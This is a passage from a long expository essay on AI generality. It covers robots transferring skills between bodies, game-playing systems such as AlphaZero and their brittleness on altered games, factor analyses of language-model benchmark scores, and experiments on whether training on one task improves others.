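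The first row comes from *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). Videos of people gave a result of 54.3 per cent, with a standard error of about ten points, which is nearly the same as the result for videos of another robot. The measure is progress through a task, so a robot could score 55 per cent without ever finishing. *LAP* (2026) counts completed tasks. Its method describes movements in ordinary language during training, so that the descriptions mean much the same for different bodies. Some of its results are zero, which shows that a model can be good at several tasks with one body and useless with another.

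Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that enabled a robot to fold laundry although the training data contained no examples of that robot doing so. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports an 80 per cent success rate with T-shirts, which the company says is about what experienced human operators achieve when they first control the same robot remotely. The training data did include other robots folding clothes, so the model transferred a known skill to a new body rather than working out folding from nothing.

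Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a version of Google DeepMind's latest model can usually learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples. She also says the company's robots still need to become faster and more precise.

Most of these figures come from the developers. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a room arranged to avoid problems. Success rates are better evidence than videos, but the developers usually choose the tasks. Transfer between robot bodies seems to be real. It is largest where a robot has little data of its own, and nobody has yet shown that it can make a robot as reliable at all of a household's chores as the towel folder is at folding towels.

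### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Games don't involve these problems with friction and loose sleeves, and computers mastered games much earlier. In 1958 Allen Newell and two colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In the 1970s Newell still expected chess to involve a broad range of mental abilities.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked ahead through possible moves and replies, examining 100 million to 200 million positions a second. To score a position, it checked for about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file, and added up their values, which its builders had largely set by hand with the help of grandmasters. Much of this work ran on 480 chips that were designed for chess and could do nothing else.

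This approach failed at Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and experts cannot easily say what makes a position good. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks in place of handwritten rules. One network learned from human games to suggest promising moves, and another learned to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo then improved by playing against versions of itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

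AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, did without human games. It starts with the rules and a network whose settings are random, and repeats three steps:

1. It plays games against itself. Before each move it uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would have suggested alone.
2. It trains the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner.
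3. It returns to the first step with the improved network, which makes the search stronger again.

In the second step, training reduces the quantity

*(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)*

for each position, along with a small term that discourages extreme settings. Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. For each possible move *a*, *π(a)* is how much of the search went on that move, and *p(a)* is the probability that the network gave it. The formula contains nothing about chess or Go.

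DeepMind used this method, with nearly the same settings, to train versions of AlphaZero for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Each version beat one of the strongest existing programs at its game. In 1,000 games of chess against the program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

AlphaZero used a fairly general training method to produce specialised players. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of its three games, chess, shogi and Go, and the chess network could not take a shogi board as input. Researchers later studied chess under nine altered sets of rules, such as a ban on castling, and trained a new network from scratch for each.

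The method also needed a huge amount of practice. The chess network learned from about 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

MuZero, published in 2019, plans without being given the rules of the game. It learns its own model of what will happen after each move, including only what it needs to predict rewards, good moves and likely results. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games. Its median score on these was about 20 times that of a human tester, on a scale where zero is the score from pressing buttons at random. DeepMind again trained a separate network for every game.

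### Uses outside games

In 2019, Chollet surveyed these game-playing systems and noted that nobody had yet found a use for them outside games. Researchers soon found uses by working out how to present other problems as games.

Multiplying two grids of numbers, or matrices, is one of the most common operations in computing. The school method for two four-by-four grids takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, built on AlphaZero, searched for shorter methods by playing a one-player game in which every extra multiplication lost the player a point. It found a method that takes 47, for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaDev, a related system, found faster ways to sort short lists, and engineers added them to a widely used programming library in 2022. DeepMind also adapted MuZero to control the compression of YouTube videos, and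 reported that this reduced their data by about four per cent on average.

The most important case is probably mathematics. In 2024 AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's method with a language model and wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean does for a proof what the rules do for a game of Go, because it tells the system with certainty whether it has succeeded. (AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is sometimes included in this list, but it learned mainly from known structures and not by playing against itself.)

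All of these uses required new training, and engineers usually needed a lot of ingenuity to turn the problem into a game. The network that plays Go contributed nothing to sorting lists. So Chollet's remark about the methods is out of date, but this doesn't affect his main argument that a system's skill at a game is poor evidence of its other abilities.

### Small changes to familiar games

If a trained player is as narrow as this suggests, even a slight change to the game it was trained on might make it fail. Several teams have tried making such changes.

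In 2015 a DeepMind network learned to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. It learned from the screen alone and scored about 401 points, compared with about 32 for a professional games tester. Two years later, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained a similar network on their own version of Breakout and then moved the paddle slightly higher up the screen, a change a person would hardly notice. The network's average score was close to zero, and even when the researchers gave it the objects' positions, it averaged only about 11. Their own system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, averaged about 41 on the altered game without further training.

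Any change to a game might make it harder until the player gets used to it, so in 2025 Quentin Delfosse and colleagues tested trained networks on Atari games that had been made easier. In the original Pong, a simple game of table tennis, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so a network can learn to watch that paddle instead of the ball. In one variant, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, which should help the player. People had no trouble with the simplified games, but the networks did much worse on them. The networks had learned a shortcut that worked only as long as the opponent behaved as usual.

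The comparison with people is a little unfair, because people bring a lifetime of other learning to their first video game. In a 2018 study, Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that ladders, enemies and solid ground no longer looked like what they were, and disabled familiar physics such as gravity. The time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to about 20. The networks' lack of such prior knowledge explains much of the difference between them and people, but it does not make the networks any more general. A high score at Breakout leads observers to assume that a network has the kind of knowledge about balls and ladders that people bring from elsewhere.

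OpenAI Five played a much more complicated game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five players compete, each player controlling a character with its own powers. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions by two games to none, after practice equivalent to about 45,000 years of play. The two sides could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and the organisers banned a few of the game's features. OpenAI had tried to train the system with 25 characters, but with these it reached roughly the top five per cent of players, well below the champions' standard, and its developers ran out of time to improve it before the match.

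Afterwards OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for several days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, but 29 teams found ways to beat it and won 42 games between them. Chollet counted these defeats as evidence of brittleness, since ordinary players had needed only a few days to discover strategies that worked. They are weaker evidence than the altered Atari games, because OpenAI Five's overall record was excellent and the best human teams also lose sometimes. But OpenAI Five had stopped learning before the public games began, so it could not change its play after losing twice to the same trick, as a human team would.

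Go provides the clearest case, because the rules stayed the same. KataGo, a freely available program trained by methods much like AlphaZero's, plays far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

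The attacking program wins by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's small groups, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

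Positions like these almost never arise between good players, so very few of them came up in KataGo's millions of practice games. In a follow-up study, the researchers tested three ways of defending Go programs, including extra training against the attack. New attackers still won most of their games against each defended program.

So KataGo's superhuman win rate against normal opponents showed only that it could judge whether a group of stones was safe in the kinds of position that it and its opponents usually produced. Human chess and Go ratings have the same limitation, but strong human Go players seem to learn something that also applies to rings of stones.

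### Whether narrow success is a step towards generality

The first of the four fallacies in Mitchell's 2021 essay is to count each narrow success as a step towards human-level AI. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. Mitchell thinks that people who commit it keep running into the same obstacle, which is that machines lack common sense.

The evidence from trained systems supports her view. Nobody could have improved Deep Blue, OpenAI Five or KataGo step by step until it could do the laundry, and the altered games show that some such systems had not fully learned even the task they were famous for. Similarly, making the sprinting robots fast enough to run the 100 metres in four seconds would bring them no closer to folding a shirt.

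But even when a machine can do only one task, the methods and hardware behind it can be useful for others. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train programs to play Go and Atari games, and later to train robots to run. OpenAI used the same algorithm and much of the same code for its Dota players and for the robot hand that turned the block. Manufacturers developed graphics chips mainly for video games, and researchers then found them very well suited to neural networks. AlphaZero's chess network was trained on thousands of Google's neural-network chips, which could equally well train a translation system. In this respect AlphaZero was a better sign of wider progress than Deep Blue, which used 480 chips designed for chess.

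Moravec's paradox also suggests that some tasks people find hard may be easy for machines. People took chess to be a sign of deep intelligence until computers could play it, then decided it had been easy all along. If they were wrong about chess, they might also have been wrong to assume that advanced mathematics would be hard for machines. Lee notes that AI models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago but in 2026 solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

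Lee partly reconciles the two sides by arguing that developers know how to reach superhuman performance at any task they can reproduce in a training environment. Chess, Go, programming and formal proof qualify, because a computer can generate unlimited practice and check the results exactly. Running also qualifies, because a floor is easy to simulate. Folding clothes and negotiating with a client do not, because nobody can simulate cloth or people well enough. On this view, AlphaZero's success was good evidence about other tasks with plentiful practice and clear scoring, and almost no evidence about the rest.

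The boundary is less firm than Lee suggests. The robot hand learned to turn a block in a simulator that only roughly matched reality, and robots are starting to learn to handle objects from one another's data, without a simulator. But these methods are slower, and the results so far are much less reliable than a Go program's.

The reply to Mitchell also looks stronger in hindsight than it would have at the time. AlphaGo's methods proved useful elsewhere and most of Deep Blue's did not, yet in both cases the public saw a champion lose to a machine. No one could have told from the match results which methods would spread. A better indication came in 2017, when one learning method, with hardly any changes, mastered three different games.

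## Correlations between language models' benchmark scores

Unlike AlphaZero's chess network, which could take only one kind of test, a language model can attempt almost any test that can be written down. Researchers can therefore repeat Spearman's analysis with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, standardise the columns and correlate them with one another. If the correlations are positive, they extract a general factor or calculate the first principal component, and the two methods usually give similar results.

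Many researchers use *parallel analysis* to decide how many factors to keep. They shuffle each column of the score table separately, so that the scores no longer belong to the right models and any remaining correlation is due to chance. After thousands of shuffles, they keep a factor from the real table only if it is larger than about 95 per cent of those from the shuffled tables.

Models differ from pupils in ways that affect the results. They are not a random sample from a population. Companies release a new model because it does better than the last one, most models learn from much the same text, and their makers know which benchmarks others will use to judge them.

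### How many factors researchers have found

Ryan Burnell and colleagues did the first study of this kind in 2023, with 29 models and 34 tasks. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and the factors also correlated with one another. The analysis fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell's team had expected with so few models.

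In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They tried to group 12 benchmarks by broad abilities that psychologists have found in people, such as reasoning and reading, but these groupings did not fit the scores. The model that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They preferred to interpret the general factor as achievement rather than intelligence.

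*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, including tests of science, programming and mathematics. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

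Models' scores on creative tasks are also correlated. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of tasks, such as writing stories, making jokes and proposing scientific ideas. They averaged the results into six domains and found one factor that accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance. Other AI models graded 24 of the 67 sets, and a shared preference among these graders for certain styles of prose could have raised the correlations, but the factor also appeared in tasks scored by formula. On five tasks given to both models and people, creativity was more general in the models.

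The 81.5 per cent is not directly comparable with the 75 per cent for the ten benchmarks, because averaging many tasks into one domain score cancels out much of what is peculiar to each task and so raises the correlations. Even when the factor is strong, the best models can differ in what they do well. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, came first in problem solving but was not in the top five in any other domain.

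A post on the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement about the number of factors to the choice of tests. A factor analysis can only find abilities that its tests cover, and psychologists spent decades putting together a broad enough set for people. Nobody has yet done this for AI, which may need different tests.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assumes a single dimension in order to compare models that never took the same tests. Its Capabilities Index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. The model's expected score is then

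*1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

where *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, compares it to rating chess puzzles on the same scale as chess players. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1, models with capabilities of 120, 140 and 160 should score 12, 50 and 88 per cent. Once most models score close to 100 per cent, Epoch AI can use harder benchmarks to place new ones, as long as some models have taken both the old tests and the new.

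The resulting numbers look more precise than they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that, as with IQ, the assumptions of the statistical model determine the size of each step. A rise from 120 to 140 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 160.

The single dimension fits the scores fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a good score on one coding test predicts good scores in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts good scores on other coding tests. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would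 rank those two in the same order.

### Size and release date as overall quality

The model used earlier for athletes shows how large this effect can be. Let *Q* stand for everything that makes newer and more expensive models better all round, mainly computing power and the know-how accumulated by their release date. Let *M* stand for a developer's emphasis on code over mathematics. Suppose that a unit of *Q* adds one point to each of the coding and mathematics scores, while a unit of *M* adds half a point to the coding score and takes half a point from the mathematics score. *M* has a variance of 1, and the noise in each score has a variance of 0.25. All these figures are invented.

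| Group of models | *Var(Q)* | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released over several years | 4 | 3.75 | 0.83 |
| Released in one year | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Leading models of one season | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Developers face the same trade-off in all three groups. Someone who looked only at the first group would conclude that coding and mathematics are almost the same ability. Among the best current models, however, a model's score in one would not help predict its score in the other.

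Two studies have measured part of this effect in real models. Kearns used 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's number of parameters predicted. With 19 tasks, these averages imply that the first component explains about 66 per cent of the variance before the adjustment and 51 per cent after it. Size therefore accounts for some of the general factor in this sample, but most of it remains.

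Kearns goes further and describes the general factor as a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one of five factors accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis converts the scores with a logistic curve and allows size to influence the factors, and its two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. When Kearns converted the scores but left out size, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent. The conversion therefore split up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

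Krakauer removed the effect of release date instead. He collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks. These were GPQA Diamond, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). The first component captured 90 per cent of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted the general improvement over time, the component's share fell to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71.

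Neither study controlled for both model size and release date, and even the two together would not fully measure how much a developer spent. The number of parameters does not measure the amount or quality of the training text. Models released on the same date can also differ greatly in size, as the three versions of Claude 3 that Anthropic announced together in 2024 probably do. Better measures of spending would presumably reduce the correlations further.

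It is less clear that researchers should remove these effects. Walker and Caddigan's objection about decathletes' heels applies here too. A correlation is evidence of generality if extra computing power gives a model an ability that it uses in many tasks, but the scores could correlate just as strongly if the extra power only lets a company train its model on more coding and mathematics problems.

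### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to specialise. To show this, he divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using all his main benchmarks except GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
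| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then appeared, separating models that are good at long chains of reasoning from those that mainly recall what they learned in training.

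Four models are far too few to show this. In Krakauer's parallel analysis, shuffled scores for seven models gave a first component that explained 64 per cent or more of the variance about one time in 20. With four models, chance would produce that figure more often. The scores from the last period are therefore compatible with no general factor, but they would not be very surprising if the factor were as strong as in mid-2024. Krakauer accepts that the second dimension is only tentative until there are more data.

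The fall between the two middle periods has better support. With GPQA Diamond included and seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in how companies built their models, reasoning that there is little time for general progress between models released within six months of each other. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, and MATH scores rose by an average of 34 percentage points a year across his data, so general progress could easily have inflated the 92 per cent.

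The average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between these periods, so the later models were nearer to full marks and probably nearer to one another. That would mean a smaller *Var(Q)* in the athletics model, which would lower the correlations even if no company had specialised. When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release, keeping the earlier ones in the analysis, the first component's share on four benchmarks hardly moved, peaking at 95.5 per cent and ending at 93.3.

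Tests that have become too easy can also weaken correlations. Suppose several good models would average about 95 per cent on a very long test, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between them. On a version with only 200 questions, chance would add noise with a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 1.5 points. About half of the variance in the scores would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.9 with a perfectly reliable test would appear as 0.9 × √0.5, or about 0.64.

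This may explain why Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He takes it as a sign that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But MMLU-Pro did not exist when the early models came out, so the comparison relies on recent models, most of which already scored near the maximum on HumanEval.

Krakauer also found that the benchmarks' weights in the first component shifted when he added the model DeepSeek V3, and he links this to the growing use of tools such as web search. However, removing only DeepSeek V3 from the full set of models shifted the weights almost as much (5.6 degrees, compared with 6.4), so this one unusual model could account for most of the shift.

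### Trade-offs beneath the general factor

To look for trade-offs, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on all five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative. He concluded that once the general factor is removed, models gain some skills at the expense of others.

This is one of the methods that Walker and Caddigan rejected for decathletes because it removes too much. In Krakauer's data it is possible to work out how much. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is then above zero on some benchmarks has to be below zero on others. If the five tests had nothing in common except the general factor, and equal amounts of variance of their own, every remaining correlation would be

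*−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25*

Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24. As with Ironman athletes sorted by finishing time, this negative average is not evidence of a trade-off.

After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a positive correlation (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had a strongly negative one (−0.80). Krakauer interprets this as a division between reasoning and the routine execution of steps. It could also be a division between hard tests and easy ones. A model that goes from good to very good gains a lot on GPQA Diamond but little on the primary school arithmetic of GSM8K, where it was already close to full marks. Its GSM8K score therefore falls relative to its own average, even though it makes no more mistakes than before.

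Subtracting the effect of release date does not force any correlation to be negative, because release dates are not calculated from test scores. When Krakauer did this, the same two pairs had the strongest correlations, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond still correlated at +0.47. Models that were better at arithmetic than expected for their release date therefore tended to be better than expected at graduate-level science too.

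None of this rules out a second factor. No second factor passed Krakauer's parallel analysis, but on the main benchmarks none could have passed. Each of the five tests contributes one unit of variance, and the first component accounted for 4.5 of the five units. That left 0.5 units for a second component, while the threshold for passing was about 1.5.

A larger set of benchmarks gives some evidence of a second component. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, including video games, computer-aided design and work in a simulated company. The first component captured only about half of the variance, perhaps because the tests were more varied than Krakauer's. The second was on the borderline of what chance would produce. Its largest positive weights were on *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its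 own, for instance to operate a computer. Its negative weights were on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 scored lowest.

As with the decathletes, a later component must have both positive and negative weights, so the contrast does not show that training Claude to use a computer made it worse at mathematics. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have affected such a small component. But the requirement for mixed signs does not explain why five models from one company are at the top. Anthropic was known to concentrate on coding agents, and the component probably reflects that choice, much as *M* would in the athletics model.

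### Predicting the next benchmark

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and do so because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. But developers may also be finding that such training carries over to other tasks.

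Whichever explanation is right, the general factor is useful for predicting results on a new benchmark that resembles the old ones. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and used models' results on the other 18 to predict how the top fifth of models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's own factors and 1.47 with principal components, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicting from model size alone gave an error of 3.56 and was the worst method on all 19 tasks. All the methods did badly on a puzzle about who is lying and another about when someone could have visited a place. The setting also made prediction fairly easy, because all 19 tasks were multiple-choice and came from the same benchmark.

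The general factor predicts which of two models will score higher on a new benchmark more reliably when the models are further apart on that factor. The average loading in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis was about 0.86. Suppose a new benchmark has the same loading, and its specific part is normally distributed and unrelated to the factor. A model two standard deviations ahead of another on the general factor then has about a 99 per cent chance of scoring higher on the new benchmark. If it is only a fifth of a standard deviation ahead, as one leading model might be of another, the chance is about 59 per cent.

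This calculation requires knowing the new benchmark's loading, which researchers can only estimate after testing some models on it. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but results on one part, Raven's matrices presented as pictures, correlated at only 0.09. GPT-5 solved 28 per cent of these puzzles and Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, solved 49 per cent, while people averaged 81 per cent. Both correlations are uncertain because the study tested so few models.

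Even the format of a task can make a large difference to a model's score. In another of the tests, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening any known to be empty. When Haznitrama and colleagues described the easy version in words, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1. When they showed it as a picture, Gemini 3 Pro still had a perfect score, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped to 0.63 and six of the ten models scored below 0.05. People did about equally well with both. Nobody could have predicted these results from written tests alone.

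A general factor among models, like *g* in people, gives no information about tasks that all of them fail. Benchmarks also aren't a random sample of what people might want a machine to do. Their makers tend to choose tasks that a computer can score, and Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them.

Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general factor predicts results on an unusual benchmark that could not have been in any model's training data. If it did, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so a test that seems unusual to a person may closely resemble a model's training data.

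## Training experiments: does learning one task help with others?

Epoch AI's two explanations of the general factor predict different results when a researcher trains a model on one task alone. In the "deep" world, training in mathematics should also raise programming scores, and in the "contingent" world it should not. The scores of finished models can't show which explanation is right, because developers train those models on many tasks. But a model, unlike an athlete, can be copied, so a researcher can train one of two identical copies on task A and then test both on task B. The copies have the same size, earlier training and release date, so apart from chance, any difference on task B comes from the training on task A.

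Most of these experiments start from a *pretrained* model, which has already learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Researchers then train it further in one of two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce, word by word, worked examples that are often written by a stronger model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards the successful ones.

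### The same problems taught in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods using only mathematics problems. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. One copy learned from a larger model's solutions, which the researchers kept only if the final answer was right. Another copy learned by reinforcement from the answers alone. These are the average scores on 12 benchmarks, four in each group:

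| Tests | Before training | Worked examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both copies learned mathematics, but the one that studied worked examples lost more than half of its score in the last group. Nearly all of its improvement in the middle group came from one planning test, on which both copies rose from 10.7 to more than 65. Without that test, the worked examples added less than one point to the average, while reinforcement learning added 9.5. In programming, the worked examples lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6.

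Some of the losses are too large to be simple forgetting. On a yes-or-no test of whether a passage contains invented information, the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, though guessing would score about 50. The trained copy presumably no longer answered in a form that the marking program could read. That makes it less useful to anyone who wants a yes or a no, but it doesn't mean that the model lost the knowledge it needed.

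Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much each one changes the model. Reinforcement learning makes some of the text the model already tends to write more likely, while worked examples train it to imitate someone else's writing word by word. They found that the worked examples had changed the model's word probabilities more, even on questions unrelated to mathematics. They also tested more than 20 publicly available models, and those trained by reinforcement were consistently better at keeping or improving their other skills.

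*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. After training on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 43.4 to 10.1. Even its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 71.6 to 65.8. After training on 5,000 worked conversations, its MATH-500 score was 46.2. But in one of the game experiments below, worked examples raised almost every score.

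### Which subjects help which

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. The study compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they were built from. On average, the training raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects it covered and lowered it by 3.19 points in others. One programming model gained 30 points at programming and lost 23 in other subjects.

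Released models differ in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped much with questions about law, finance or medicine. Training on these knowledge-heavy questions helped more with mathematics and programming than with other fields of knowledge. The researchers conclude that transfer depends on whether two tasks need similar reasoning steps. This is close to Thorndike's idea of identical elements, although it is easier to recognise "similar reasoning" after seeing the results than before.

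Hu's results may differ from those of Huan's team largely because the models had different training beforehand. Huan's team started with a model that had only been pretrained, while most of the models in Hu's comparison had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length. A model with this extra training has fewer easy improvements left to make in any subject.

Earlier training also seems to determine which subjects can benefit. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects, and tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training was in another subject. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting the output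 of code improved appreciably only with training on the same subject. The pattern was the same in both models. Cheng and colleagues point out that the first three subjects are common in pretraining text and the others rare. They suggest that training in one subject can help a model use what it already knows about another, but that it has to learn unfamiliar skills directly. This link to pretraining is an inference, however, and the subjects differ in ways other than how common they are.

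Transfer between two subjects can also depend on which one the model is trained on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports statistical lower limits on accuracy for every pairing of four subjects. Training on mathematics raised the limit for general reasoning by 25.9 points and helped every other subject. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the limit for mathematics by four points. A correlation could not show this difference, because it is the same in both directions. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) adds that training on a subject in which a model improves quickly may do little for other subjects, so a developer who picks training data by speed of progress can end up with a narrow model.

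### Better at mathematics without practising it

Yin and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts of different kinds. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered ordinary chat requests, and a second network, trained on people's preferences, graded its replies without a correct answer to compare them with.

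| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat replies) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Chat practice raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as mathematics practice did. Mathematics practice raised the programming score as much as chat practice did, although the mathematics problems contained almost no programming. In a further test, most of the gain in mathematics and programming appeared after only 1,000 prompts. A thousand chat requests are unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics. It probably already had the skill, and both kinds of practice taught it to use that skill more reliably, though the network that graded the chat replies may also have rewarded sound reasoning.

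Sometimes the model only learns where to write its answer. Many marking programs look first for an answer in a "box", a piece of mathematical notation that frames the final result. Models trained on mathematics tend to box their answers, even to questions about other subjects. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested four models of 7 billion parameters and the models they had been trained from, and marked the same outputs twice. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the usual marking programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points. A program that accepted a clearly stated answer inside or outside a box found a gain of 4.0 points, so 82 per cent of the reported gain came from the change of format.

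This is a serious problem for claims about transfer, but format does not explain every gain. It accounted for about 2 per cent of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with a different method. Lyu also wrote new prompts instead of repeating the published tests, so the 82 per cent figure cannot be used to correct any particular published score. In mathematics, both the original and the trained models usually boxed their answers, and format made almost no difference. Yin and colleagues also checked this on MATH-500 and found that, before training, their model reasoned correctly but formatted the answer badly on 1.8 per cent of problems and reasoned wrongly on 26.6 per cent. After training, it reasoned wrongly on about 20 per cent.

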